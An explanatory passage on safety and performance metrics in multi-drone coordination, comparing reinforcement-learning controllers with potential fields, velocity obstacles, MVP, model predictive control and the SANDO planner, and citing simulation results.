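# Safety and performance when reinforcement learning coordinates multiple drones

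## What is compared when a drone fleet is tested for safety and performance?

Multi-drone coordination means controlling several drones in shared airspace so that each does its part of a job without hitting the others. Civilian fleets deliver parcels, relay radio signals, carry loads together, fly in formation and search disaster areas. A lone drone has to cope with obstacles, wind and its own motors. In a fleet, the right move for each drone also depends on what its neighbours are about to do, and swerving away from one neighbour can take it towards another.

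Engineers build controllers for drone fleets in two broad ways. One is reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a controller by trial and error, nearly always in simulation, to collect as much reward as possible. The other is to design the controller by hand or compute it from a model of the drone. Examples include a set of right-of-way rules and a planner that recalculates the path many times a second. When such a controller is compared with a learned one, it is called the non-learning baseline.

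A fair test gives both controllers the same task. It measures safety by how often drones collide or nearly collide, and performance by how much of the job they finish and how fast. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) presents a similar benchmark for single drones and other simple machines. It can score a learned and a classical controller using the same penalty, which grows as the machine strays from its reference path. Separately, it checks at every step whether the machine has broken a limit on its position, speed or motor commands.

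### Eight drones swapping places

In *Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Batra, Huang and colleagues trained controllers in a simulated room measuring ten metres each way, then flew them on real palm-sized quadrotors (drones with four rotors). In one of several similar training tasks, two teams of four small drones hover some distance apart until each team's goals jump to where the other team is, so the teams have to fly through each other. This set-up illustrates the basic terms of reinforcement learning (RL).

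The *state* is a full description of the scene at one moment, including every drone's position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, and all the goals. The *observation* is the part of the state available to one drone. In the eight-drone simulations, it was the drone's own state and the relative positions and velocities of six neighbours. The *action* is the command, here four numbers that set the thrust of the four motors. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns an observation into an action. Batra and colleagues used a neural network as the policy.

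The *reward* is a number that the simulator returns after each action. In this setup, it subtracts points for distance from the goal and 5 points for each new collision. It also subtracts a smaller proximity penalty when another drone is within two frame-widths, and this penalty grows as the gap closes. A collision loses as many points as hovering one metre from the goal for five seconds.

Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of discounted rewards,

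$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Batra and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99 with 100 decisions a second, so a penalty one second away carries about 37% of its full weight, and a penalty five seconds away less than 1%. Nothing in this procedure forbids a collision. A collision lowers the score, and the policy learns to avoid it as far as avoiding it pays.

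### Several learners, each with a partial view

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several controllers act, and usually learn, in one shared environment. The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) uses it for small quadrotors and air taxis. The next state depends on the actions of all the drones, but each drone has to choose its own action from its own observation. The quadrotors observe others within 4 metres, and the air taxis within 5 kilometres. In addition to the reward, the problem includes a condition that every pair of drones must stay at least a set distance apart at all times, which applies to 10 pairs with five drones and 120 with sixteen.

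Learning from a partial view is hard, partly because the other drones are learning too, so a manoeuvre that worked early in training may fail once their behaviour changes. The usual remedy is to train the drones centrally and have each drone act on its own. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) sorts MARL methods into three types: central in both training and use, separate in both, and central in training only, which it describes as the most common. A fully central controller needs fast, reliable communication in flight, whereas central training needs it only in the simulator. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that, during central training, the algorithm may use any information that a drone will later lack, including the other drones' policies.

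In practice, the extra information mostly goes to a *critic*, a second network that estimates future reward. The training algorithm uses this estimate to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. Because the critic is not used in flight, it can use information about the whole scene during training, while the policy works from local observations.

Centralized training need not include every drone. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, simulated two delivery companies over a suburb of Dallas. Each company's drones pooled their experience and shared one policy, which the company kept private from the other.

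Three training algorithms come up again and again in this field:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) improves a policy in small steps, by clipping each update so that the training gains nothing from moving the new policy far from the old one.
- MAPPO is the multi-agent form of PPO, with a critic that sees central information during training, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out.
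- Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds to the reward a bonus for varied actions, which keeps the policy exploring; *Robust SAC-Enabled UAV-RIS Assisted Secure MISO Systems With Untrusted EH Receivers* (2026) applies it to positioning a drone that supports a radio link.

### What counts as a collision

A collision is contact between two drones or between a drone and something else. A loss of separation, which papers also call an intrusion or a near collision, occurs when two drones come closer than a required distance, whether or not they touch. A controller's safety margin is any distance it keeps beyond what it needs to avoid contact.

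The required distance between aircraft varies widely. Choi and colleagues set it at half a metre for small quadrotors and 1,500 feet, about 460 metres, for air taxis. Sharifi and colleagues record a "loss of well clear" when drones are less than 500 metres apart and a "near mid-air collision" when they are less than 100 metres apart. They sometimes call the second event a collision, although the drones may be 99 metres apart. Their collision counts therefore can't be compared directly with those of Batra and colleagues, who count actual contacts.

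Results also depend on what the simulator does after a collision. In *GCBF+* (2024), a study of learned collision avoidance with up to 1,024 simulated drones, drones that collide keep flying, so a drone can hit three others and still reach its goal. Batra and colleagues' simulator knocks both drones off course with a random push and twist. Sharifi and colleagues' simulator removes both drones, which leaves less traffic for the drones behind them. Removing drones can badly distort a count, as happened with the weakest method they compared, in which twenty drones changed speed at random. These drones had 7.99 near mid-air collisions per run on average, but only 0.10 at the intersection where all four routes cross. That count was low because most of the drones had already been removed at the two merging points before the intersection, not because the intersection was safer than anywhere else.

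### Six contacts, five collision rates

A collision rate means little unless the reader knows its denominator. Suppose a fleet of five drones makes 100 one-minute flights, with ten commands a second. In six of those flights, two drones collide once in mid-air, and the contact lasts one time step.

| Counted per | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | 6 of 100 | 6% |
| Drone | 12 of 500 | 2.4% |
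| Pair of drones | 6 of 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Time step | 6 of 60,000 | 0.01% |
| Minute of one drone's flight | 12 in 500 | 0.024 per minute per drone |

All five are correct, and a report of the experiment could use any of them. Batra and colleagues report collisions per minute per drone. Before extra training, their eight-drone policy had a rate of 0.02, or about one collision per drone every 50 minutes of flight. Choi and colleagues report loss of separation as a share of time steps. Their air-taxi figures range from 0.021% to 0.129%, and the highest is equivalent to about one second in every 13 minutes of recorded flight.

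*GCBF+* defines the safety rate as the percentage of drones that never collide during a run, so if 15 out of 100 drones collide, the safety rate is 85%. A collision rate based on flights would instead count the whole run as one flight with a collision, so a hundred runs like it would have a collision rate of 100%.

Published results can also look very different depending on what is counted. In one of Sharifi and colleagues' tests, two fleets with learned policies achieved a mission success rate of 97.75%, where success meant that a drone finished without a near mid-air collision. The same test averaged 0.22 near mid-air collisions per run of twenty drones, so more than one run in five had one, unless several fell in the same run. The result would look considerably worse to a regulator who counts near-collisions per hour of shared airspace than to an operator who counts the roughly 2% of drones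 that failed.

### How much of the job is done

Performance measures depend on the task. They include the amount of data relayed, the number of parcels delivered, and each drone's distance from its assigned place in a formation. For navigation, the usual measures are travel time and the goal-reaching rate, which is the share of drones that arrive before a time limit.

Average travel time can mislead because it includes only flights that arrive, so a controller that fails on every difficult flight can still have a short average. *PA-SaR* (2026), a study of search-and-rescue robots, avoids this by comparing durations only on test scenarios that both controllers finished.

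Collision-free completion, the share of flights that finish the task without any collision, measures safety and performance together. It can rank planners differently than completion alone. *PA-SaR* tested three non-learning planners in 500 simulated scenarios. The plain planner finished most often, in 97.2% of runs, but it both finished and avoided hitting terrain, a victim or fire in only 50.2%. A planner that adjusted its safety margin during the run did both in 81.2%. A planner with a fixed margin did both in only 34.4%, although it never hit terrain or a victim.

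The share of runs that are both completed and collision-free has to be measured directly, because the two separate rates do not determine it. Wu and Scaglione (2026), in *Geometric Pareto Control*, tested a reference planner among moving obstacles. It completed 83% of runs and was collision-free in 42%. Given those rates, the share of runs that were both could be anywhere between 25% and 42%, and the measured share was 35%.

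*Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) argues that this combined measure is the fair way to judge safety and goal-reaching together. In the paper's simulations with obstacles, MAPPO brought nearly all its vehicles to their goals, but its safety rate was close to zero. The goal-reaching rate alone would have made that policy look excellent. However, the combined measure counts all failures equally, so a drone that hovers until its battery runs low and one that drops a parcel through a windscreen each count as one uncompleted flight.

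### The Pareto front

One way to avoid merging the two sides is to keep both axes and discard only the controllers that lose on both. A controller dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The controllers that no other dominates form what *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and the wider literature call the Pareto set, and their scores form the Pareto front. (Many papers use "front" for both.) On the front, more safety costs performance and more performance costs safety. Here are four invented controllers with 100 flights each:

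| Controller | Flights with a collision | Flights that finish | Collision-free completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 70 | 70 |
| B | 4 | 90 | 88 |
| C | 12 | 98 | 87 |
| D | 6 | 85 | 81 |

B has fewer collisions and more finished flights than D, so on the first two measures there is no reason to choose D over B. None of A, B and C dominates another on those measures, so all three are on the Pareto front. B and C score almost the same on collision-free completion, although C collides three times as often as B.

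To rank the three, someone has to decide how much a collision counts against a finished flight. Suppose each finished flight earns one point and each flight with a collision loses $w$ points. Then A scores $70 - w$, B scores $90 - 4w$ and C scores $98 - 12w$. C wins if $w$ is below 1, B wins if it is between 1 and about 6.7, and A wins if it is higher. The right $w$ can't be determined from the flight data. It might be below 1 for ten-gram toys flying over a safety net and above 6.7 for cargo drones flying over a school.

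Published scores can also depend on how safety is weighted against performance. *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) uses a weighted combination of the share of drones that survive an obstacle field and their energy efficiency. More cautious settings used more energy, so the weights affect which setting scores best. The setting chosen for uses where safety matters most has a worst-case survival rate of 95.0%.

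The weights on different objectives in an RL reward are set before training starts. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) object that this leaves the trade-off to engineers, who have to guess what the people responsible for the decision would prefer. The engineers also have to guess how the weights will affect the outcome, since doubling the weight on one objective may not double the result. Hayes and colleagues would rather show the decision-maker a range of policies with their outcomes and let that person choose.

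One controller can perform better while another is safer. *A Cross-Layered Multi-Drone Coordination for Medical Supply Delivery during Disaster Response Management* (2026) tests learned methods including VDN and QMIX, which differ mainly in how they combine the drones' individual value estimates during training. Drones trained with VDN delivered more supplies and completed more missions, while those trained with QMIX had fewer collisions with obstacles and with each other.

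Measured results are also less precise than they look in a table. Even with 500 runs, *PA-SaR* could only narrow the plain planner's collision rate to between 43.7% and 52.4%. Telling A's 1% from B's 4% with any confidence would take far more than 100 flights each.

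## How do non-learning controllers keep drones apart, and where do they lose time?

Some non-learning controllers use only the neighbours' present positions. Others project each drone's current motion forward in a straight line, and planners compute a whole path and check it for conflicts. Looking further ahead lets a drone start avoiding a collision earlier, but it requires more computing and more assumptions about what the neighbours will do.

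Two simple controllers serve as reference points. One, "do nothing", flies every drone straight to its goal and ignores the others. *Centralized Landing Flow Merging for Drones Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vlaskin, Groot and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a simulation where ten drones converge on one point before landing. On average, the drones spent at least 20 time steps per run in loss of separation. That number measures how difficult the traffic is. In nearly empty airspace, straight flight would also score well, so a low collision rate there would be weak evidence that a controller works.

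At the opposite extreme, drones that start well apart and hover avoid collisions but make no deliveries. Few engineers would choose this as a strategy, but several of the methods below make drones hover when no other safe move is available.

### Potential fields

*Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots* (Khatib, 1986) presented a method in which the goal pulls on the robot and obstacles push it away. The robot moves like a ball on a landscape, with the goal at the lowest point and a hill around each obstacle. Khatib designed the method to be fast, because path planning was much slower than a robot's reactions. The forces were simple enough to compute inside a robot arm's control loop, which ran 225 times a second.

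*FACA* (2025), which adapts the method to groups of robots, gives the standard formulas. For a drone at position $s_i$ with its goal at $g_i$ and a neighbour at $s_j$, the attractive and repulsive potentials are

$$U^A = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^A \lVert g_i - s_i\rVert^2, \qquad U^R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^R\left(\frac{1}{\lVert s_i - s_j\rVert} - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)^2.$$

The constants $\eta^A$ and $\eta^R$ set the strengths of the pull and the push, and $\sigma$ is the distance at which the push begins. The drone moves in the direction that lowers the total potential fastest. The pull is $\eta^A D$ at distance $D$ from the goal, and the push is $\eta^R(1/d - 1/\sigma)/d^2$ at distance $d$ from the neighbour.

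The controller needs only the drone's own position, its goal, and the positions of whatever is within $\sigma$. The push grows without limit as the gap closes, so a drone that could produce any force instantly would never touch anything. Real motors have limited thrust and respond with a delay, so collisions can still happen.

The usual failure is a local minimum, a place where the forces cancel before the drone reaches its goal. If $\eta^A = 1$, $\eta^R = 10$ and $\sigma = 2$ metres, with the goal 5 metres ahead and an obstacle 1 metre ahead on the same line, the pull towards the goal is 5 and the push from the obstacle is $10 \times (1 - 0.5) = 5$, so the drone stops. A gust from the side is enough to send the drone round a thin pole, but inside a U-shaped wall, the sides push it back to the middle. *Multi-UAV Formation Cooperative Obstacle Avoidance and Adaptive Shape Deformation Control*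 (2026) simulated a drone formation facing several such traps. With a plain potential field, the formation entered the first trap and stayed there, so its success rate was 0%.

Khatib acknowledged the problem in the original paper and suggested adding a slower planner that would supply intermediate goals. Rules for escaping a trap also exist, but they take time because, as *GO-Flock* (2025) points out, a drone typically has to get stuck and detect that it is stuck before it changes its forces.

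Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, found three more faults while driving a 125-kilogram wheeled robot. It would not pass between two obstacles that stood close together, because their combined push pointed straight back out of the gap. It swung from side to side along walls. In a narrow corridor, a small step in one wall made the swinging grow until the robot crashed. Their stability condition for travel alongside a wall is

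$$1 - N V (\tau + T) > 0,$$

where $V$ is the robot's speed, $\tau$ the lag of its steering, $T$ the time between commands, and $N$ a measure of how sharply the push changes with distance. A fast, heavy or slow-reacting machine therefore starts to swing first. Koren and Borenstein warned that simulations and slow robots hide the fault, and they gave up potential fields altogether.

*A cooperative obstacle avoidance control scheme for multi-quadrotor UAV formation* (Wang, 2026) uses a potential field with an adjustable repulsive force to generate a path for a virtual leader, which the real quadrotors follow in formation. The paper's stability proof covers how closely the drones track their reference signals, not whether the leader can get out of a dead end.

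### Velocity obstacles and shared responsibility

A potential field like the one above reacts the same way to an approaching neighbour as to a departing one. Velocity obstacles, a method from robotics, take motion into account. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025) explains the construction for drone traffic. A circle around the neighbour has the required separation as its radius, and two lines from one's own drone touch the circle to form a cone. If the drone's velocity relative to the neighbour points into this cone, the two drones will lose separation unless one of them changes course. Shifting the cone by the neighbour's velocity gives the velocity obstacle $VO$, the set of velocities that one's own drone must avoid.

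The simplest rule is to take the shortest way out, which means choosing the point on the edge of the forbidden set that is closest to the current velocity:

$$v_{\text{new}} = \arg\min_{v \,\in\, \partial VO} \lVert v - v_{\text{own}}\rVert.$$

This rule can make two drones dodge back and forth. Each swerves by the full amount needed to avoid the other, so at the next calculation their old courses look safe again. When they return to those courses, the conflict comes back.

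Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) divides the work. Let $u$ be the smallest change in relative velocity that resolves the conflict, and $n$ the direction pointing out of the forbidden set. Each drone makes half the change, so drone $i$ may use any velocity $v$ that satisfies

$$\left(v - \left(v_i + \tfrac{1}{2}u\right)\right)\cdot n \ge 0.$$

Every neighbour adds one such condition, which rules out half of the possible velocities. The drone then takes the remaining velocity closest to its preferred one, which is usually straight to the goal at cruising speed.

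ORCA needs the neighbours' positions, velocities and sizes, but no messages about their plans. Its guarantee covers a limited time ahead and depends on three assumptions: the measurements are exact, every drone can adopt its new velocity at once, and all the neighbours follow the same rule. If a neighbour ignores the rule, only half of the required avoidance happens. In a dense crowd, there may be no velocity that satisfies all the conditions, and the controller can only choose the one that violates them least.

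### Modified Voltage Potential

The Modified Voltage Potential method (MVP) comes from air traffic research on "free flight", the idea that aircraft keep themselves apart instead of relying on a controller on the ground. *Free Flight with Airborne Separation Assurance* (Hoekstra, 2002) summarised this idea for the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory. Despite its name, MVP works from predicted motion, as velocity obstacles do.

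First, it predicts the closest point of approach. If $p$ is the drone's position relative to the other drone and $w$ is its relative velocity, the time until closest approach and the gap at that moment are

$$t = -\frac{p \cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}, \qquad d = p + t\,w.$$

A conflict exists if the gap $\lVert d\rVert$ is smaller than the required separation $R$ and the loss of separation would begin within a set look-ahead time. MVP then widens the gap by adding a velocity in the direction of $d$:

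$$\Delta v = \frac{R - \lVert d\rVert}{t}\cdot\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}.$$

Rahman and colleagues' version enlarges $R$ slightly so that the drone does not clip the edge of the circle. When a drone has several conflicts at once, it adds up the corrections. Two equal corrections in opposite directions cancel, so the drone flies on between its neighbours with no correction.

In *eVTOL Aircraft Energy Overhead Estimation under Conflict Resolution in High-Density Airspaces* (2026), a study of electric aircraft that take off vertically, an aircraft ends the manoeuvre by returning to its original velocity once it has passed the closest point, provided that doing so would not cause a new conflict.

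MVP needs only current positions and velocities. For a single pair of drones, the added velocity is enough to keep them apart if the data are accurate, both drones respond at once and neither turns towards the other. MVP assumes that drones fly straight, so it misses any turn that a neighbour is about to make. Rahman and colleagues therefore suggest a traffic rule that a drone not in conflict must not turn in a way that creates a conflict.

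### A head-on encounter with numbers

Suppose drones A and B fly towards each other at 10 metres per second. They are 200 metres apart along their direction of travel, and their parallel paths are 10 metres apart. The required separation is 50 metres, and each drone's goal is 500 metres ahead of its starting point.

The drones close at 20 metres per second, so the closest approach comes after $200/20 = 10$ seconds, with a gap of 10 metres. They would cross the 50-metre limit after

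$$10 - \frac{\sqrt{50^2 - 10^2}}{20} \approx 7.6 \text{ seconds.}$$

The gap is 40 metres too small and the drones have 10 seconds to widen it, so MVP adds 4 metres per second sideways, or 4.1 with the small enlargement of $R$. Each drone computes its own correction independently and directs it away from the other drone, so the two corrections point in opposite directions.

The smallest velocity change that avoids the velocity obstacle is 4.0 metres per second, mostly sideways with a little braking. Under ORCA, each drone makes half of this change, so A's velocity becomes 9.6 metres per second forwards and 2.0 sideways.

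The table compares the results, assuming that each drone changes velocity instantly and heads for its goal at 10 metres per second as soon as that is safe.

| Response | Closest approach | Extra distance for A | Delay for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fly straight on | 10 m | none | none |
| Only A swerves, by the shortest way out | 50 m | 10 m | 1.0 s |
| Both follow ORCA | 50 m | 3 m | 0.5 s |
| Both follow MVP | 85 m | 8 m | 0.1 s |
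| Both hover | 200 m | – | never arrives |

MVP's delay is short because A keeps its full forward speed and adds the sideways velocity to it, briefly flying at 10.8 metres per second. A drone already at its top speed couldn't do that and would lose more time. The gap is wider than necessary because each drone makes the whole correction. The spare distance helps when measurements are poor. In simulations by Rahman and colleagues, MVP prevented more losses of separation than the shortest way out when positions and velocities contained errors, especially when the drones approached each other slowly.

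The example also shows why MVP needs its condition for returning to the old velocity. If only A swerves and it returns exactly at the closest point, the gap shrinks again to about 49 metres, just under the limit.

If the two paths lay exactly on one line, $d$ would be zero. MVP's formula would then divide by zero, and two equally small velocity changes would take the drone out of the velocity obstacle. The software needs a tie-break, such as a rule that both drones turn right.

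### Deadlock

One encounter costs a second or less in this example. The large losses occur when many drones meet and all of them give way.

If several drones converge from different sides, the only velocity that satisfies every ORCA condition may be close to zero, so the drones slow down and stop. Once they have stopped, nothing changes from one calculation to the next, and they remain in a deadlock.

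Ourari, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Nearest-Neighbor-based Collision Avoidance for Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect in a simulated delivery task. Each drone received a new destination on the same circle whenever it reached the last one, so paths kept crossing in the middle. In 100 seconds, drones using ORCA collected an average of 1.5 packages each in a fleet of four and none in a fleet of ten. With a planner based on potential fields, the average fell from 3 packages per drone with four drones to 0.25 with fourteen, and the paper shows one such fleet standing still because the forces on every drone cancelled. The learned policy kept delivering in the same test. The constant crossing makes this a severe test, and the averages come from only four runs for each fleet size.

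MVP always produces some correction, so it avoids ORCA's problem of running out of permitted velocities. Its weakness in crowds is that one correction can set off others. Rahman and colleagues note that avoidance based only on local conflicts can push a drone into the path of the next one, which then has to move as well.

### Model predictive control

Model predictive control replaces the fixed rule with an optimisation. At each step, the computer searches for the best sequence of commands over a short period ahead, called the horizon. It carries out only the first command, measures the situation again and repeats the search.

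Mümken, Schwung and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Predictive Variable Horizons in Multi-Drone Distributed Model Predictive Control*, use a version in which each drone solves its own problem. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, it minimises

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\left[\ell(x_h, u_h) + \lambda\lVert v_h\rVert^2\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert p_{i,h} - p_{j,h}\rVert \ge r_i + r_j .$$

The term $\ell$ penalises control effort and distance from the goal, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on speed. The condition on the right keeps drones $i$ and $j$ apart at every predicted step. Further conditions keep the drone within its speed and acceleration limits and inside the airspace.

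The safety radius $r$ grows with the square of the speed, as braking distance does. In these simulations, two hovering drones had to stay at least 0.8 metres apart, and two drones at the top speed of 3 metres per second had to stay at least 1.55 metres apart. Slowing down is therefore one way for drones to fit through a crowd, and one of the reasons this controller loses time.

The method needs a model of the drone and a prediction of where its neighbours will go. In this paper, each drone makes that prediction by fitting straight lines to its neighbours' observed positions, so no drone has to reveal its plans. The paper proves that the drones keep their separation and reach their goals, but the proof assumes that the optimisation has a solution at every step.

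Mümken and colleagues tested different horizons by having drones swap places through the centre of a cube. Drones with a 0.4-second horizon reacted late because they needed a full second to stop from top speed. With eight drones in a 20-metre cube, they came closer than the 0.8-metre limit in 2 of 20 runs, but never closer than 0.776 metres. The late reactions also slowed the drones. Four drones in the same cube took 24.8 seconds to swap places, compared with 12.9 seconds with a one-second horizon.

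The longer horizon took far more computing. With eight drones, one optimisation took 10.7 seconds on average, but the drones needed a new command every 0.1 seconds. None of those runs finished within the computing limit. The timings depend on the computer, but a hundredfold gap is hard to close with a faster one. The paper's own solution, which lengthens the horizon only when a drone predicts a conflict, stayed within the computing limit in all 120 runs. The four-drone swap still took 22.0 seconds, so this solution recovered only a small part of the lost flight time.

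### Planners with a guarantee

Many planners give a path a worse score the closer it comes to an obstacle. The optimisation is quick, but it may accept a collision if the path scores well enough otherwise. Other planners require separation and reject every path that breaks it. Some of these check separation only at separate moments, so they can miss a violation in between.

SANDO, a planner from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers the whole path. Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues (2026), in *SANDO*, designed it for a single drone that flies without a map among moving obstacles. It first finds a rough route through the space its sensors have observed. Next, it divides the coming flight into short pieces, usually five, and works out for each piece where every obstacle could be by then. An obstacle with a top speed of $v_{\max}$ grows in every direction by

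$$v_{\max}\,(n+1)\,\Delta t + \epsilon + \text{the drone's own half-width}$$

for piece $n$, counted from zero. Here $\Delta t$ is the duration of one piece and $\epsilon$ is an allowance for measurement error. SANDO then builds a corridor of free space around the enlarged obstacles and looks for the smoothest path that stays inside it. The paths are curves that can't leave the region spanned by a few control points, so keeping those points inside the corridor keeps the entire curve inside.

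Kondo told Zewe (2026), in *Planning system ensures a robot’s flight path will remain collision-free*, that the planner needs only the obstacles' top speed, and that with it "you know the UAV is not going to crash into anything", but the theorem in the paper has further conditions. The error in each obstacle's measured position must stay below $\epsilon$, the sensors must not underestimate the obstacle's size, and the drone must follow the planned path exactly, although a large $\epsilon$ can absorb small violations. The drone must also already be tracking every moving obstacle in the space it has observed.

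SANDO was tested in simulated forests with 50, 100 and 200 obstacles, about two-thirds of them moving. When it received the obstacles' true positions, it reached the goal without a collision in all ten runs at each density. When it had to detect them with a simulated camera, it succeeded in eight, six and four of the ten runs, respectively. Most failures happened because it detected an obstacle too late.

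With true positions, the guarantee added little time. The goal was 105 metres away, which takes at least 21 seconds at the speed limit. SANDO took 24.4 seconds in the thinnest forest and 26.3 in the densest, where its path was 118 metres long. FAPP, a planner that penalises collisions, took 22.8 seconds in the thinnest forest, but it reached the goal safely in only eight out of ten runs there and five out of ten in the densest.

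SANDO succeeded less often when it planned further ahead. In the densest forest with camera detection, planning 2 or 3 metres ahead succeeded in four runs out of ten, and planning 5 or 6 metres ahead succeeded in one. Mümken and colleagues' drones benefited from a long horizon because they predicted a single straight path for each neighbour. SANDO allows for every movement an obstacle could make, and the further ahead it plans, the more of the free space those possible movements fill. Planning further ahead also makes the optimisation take longer, so the drone updates its path less often.

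If no safe path exists, or the computer does not find one in time, SANDO continues along its previous path and hovers at the end. Its guarantee does not cover hovering, because an obstacle can drift into the drone. On one real flight, the drone began tracking an obstacle only 1.2 seconds before their closest approach. Over the next 2.5 seconds, 78% of its attempts to find a new path failed, compared with 6.6% during the rest of the flight. The drone did not collide, but it came closer to an obstacle than on any other flight in the series.

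Fleets would make such failures more likely. The obstacles in SANDO's real flights moved at about half a metre per second. If the obstacle were instead a drone flying at 5 metres per second, and each piece of the path lasted half a second, the planner would have to keep 12.5 metres clear on every side of that drone by the fifth piece, before any allowance for size or error. Two drones planning this way would each leave room for the other to fly straight at it, though neither would, and in a narrow street neither might find a path. ORCA needs less room because it assumes that the other drone will do half of the avoiding, but its guarantee fails if the other drone does not.

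## How do learned controllers compare with non-learning ones?

A learned policy needs no explicit rule about what neighbouring drones will do, because it has encountered their behaviour many thousands of times in training. In principle, it could leave less room than a planner like SANDO and depend on fewer assumptions than ORCA. Direct comparisons give mixed results. In some, the learned controller did the task faster or better with about as many collisions. In others it was less safe, and at least one learned controller was worse in both task performance and safety.

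### Merging ten drones before landing

Vlaskin and colleagues compared learned controllers with Modified Voltage Potential (MVP), which widens the predicted gap between drones at their closest approach. In each simulated run, ten drones start between 9 and 37 kilometres from a common point and must pass it with enough spacing to land one behind another.

The learned controller is a single neural network on the ground. It receives the positions and motion of all ten drones and sends each one a command, which can change its heading by up to 25 degrees and its speed by up to half a knot (about 0.26 metres per second). With MVP, each drone decides for itself. The reward at each step of training was

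$$r = -0.1\,\varphi - \mathbb{1}[\text{loss of separation}],$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between a drone's heading and the direct course to the merging point. The last term is 1 during a loss of separation and 0 otherwise.

The main test required a separation of 139 metres, half the distance used in training. Over 10,000 runs, the controller trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) and MVP both averaged zero losses of separation. Drones that did nothing to avoid each other spent at least 20 time steps per run in loss of separation, but that was measured at the wider training distance. The SAC runs were 25% shorter than the MVP runs, which would allow about a third more landings per hour if groups of ten drones followed one another without a gap.

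The average of zero must be rounded, because the SAC controller had a few bad runs. Vlaskin and colleagues report 0.015% more outliers than with MVP and conclude that MVP is marginally safer. They don't say what the percentage is of. It can't be the 10,000 runs, because one run would be 0.01% and two would be 0.02%. If the share of runs were still close to 0.015%, a landing site handling 100 such groups a day would have one extra bad run about every two months. The average alone hides this risk, which an operator might accept for a quarter less flying time, depending on how close the drones came.

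Both methods relied largely on speed changes, but the SAC controller saved time because it tended to speed the drones up, while MVP tended to slow them down. The reward has no term for flight time, but a drone loses points at every step it is off its direct course, so a shorter flight gives it fewer steps in which to lose them.

Vlaskin and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the outliers but tested neither. First, the reward combines safety with efficiency, so the controller may have given up some safety to gain efficiency. Second, the learned controller issued commands every 50 seconds, while MVP issued them every 10. They chose the longer interval partly to represent the delay of sending data to the ground and back, and partly to shorten training. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 750 metres in 50 seconds, more than five times the required separation.

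They also trained a controller with proximal policy optimization (PPO), using the same reward and the software's standard settings. It had not settled on a stable policy after 4 million training steps. It did worse than MVP on both safety and performance, because it still allowed losses of separation and put the drones into a holding pattern instead of guiding them to the merging point.

### Cruising traffic at three densities

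The landing test always used ten drones. Ribeiro, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2022), in *Distributed Conflict Resolution at High Traffic Densities with Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier compared SAC with MVP in cruising traffic and varied the number of drones. They simulated 288, 576 or 863 drones flying at once in an airspace of about 494 square kilometres, with a required horizontal separation of 50 metres. Every drone used the same policy and observed its own motion and its four nearest neighbours. They trained the policy only with 576 drones. The reward subtracted one point for each loss of separation anywhere in the airspace and did not depend on flight time.

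When both methods could change heading and speed, the policy had fewer losses of separation than MVP at the lowest density, about as many at the middle density, and more at the highest. Flight times and path lengths hardly differed, so in the densest traffic the policy was less safe without performing better. The test used only three sets of routes at each density, enough to show a trend but not to measure small differences.

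The policy's behaviour helps to explain the trend. It steered away from nearby drones even when they were not on a conflicting course, and it began to avoid head-on encounters while the other drone was still far away. This is sensible in light traffic, because a nearby drone may turn onto a conflicting course at any moment, but in dense traffic the policy's large turns took up space and created new conflicts. The policy also tended to turn the same way in every encounter. This works for two drones meeting head-on, but Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that larger groups need a better rule.

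When both methods could also change altitude, however, the policy spread the drones over roughly three layers and had fewer conflicts (predicted losses of separation) than MVP. The policy's routes were shorter, but its drones flew more slowly and took slightly longer to arrive.

In Sharifi and colleagues' simulation of delivery fleets over Dallas, two fleets with learned policies resolved conflicts better than the rule-based baselines. The policies could only make drones slow down, hold their speed or accelerate along fixed routes. This may partly explain the result, because a drone on a fixed route cannot swerve into a neighbour's path, which is the kind of error that hurt Ribeiro and colleagues' policy in dense traffic.

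### Eight small drones among obstacles

A controller that is good at avoiding obstacles may still be bad at avoiding other drones. In *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a PPO policy for quadrotors 9 centimetres across and weighing 47 grams, and compared it in simulation with two planners for groups of drones, Ego-Swarm 2 and HDSM. Eight drones either flew straight through a field of pillars or had to swap sides on the way, so that their paths crossed. Each controller made 50 runs of each task. A run succeeded only if all eight drones came within 10 centimetres of their goals without a collision.

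| Task and controller | Successful runs | Incomplete runs | Drones that hit a drone | Drones that hit an obstacle | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight: LEARN | 88% | 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.50 m/s |
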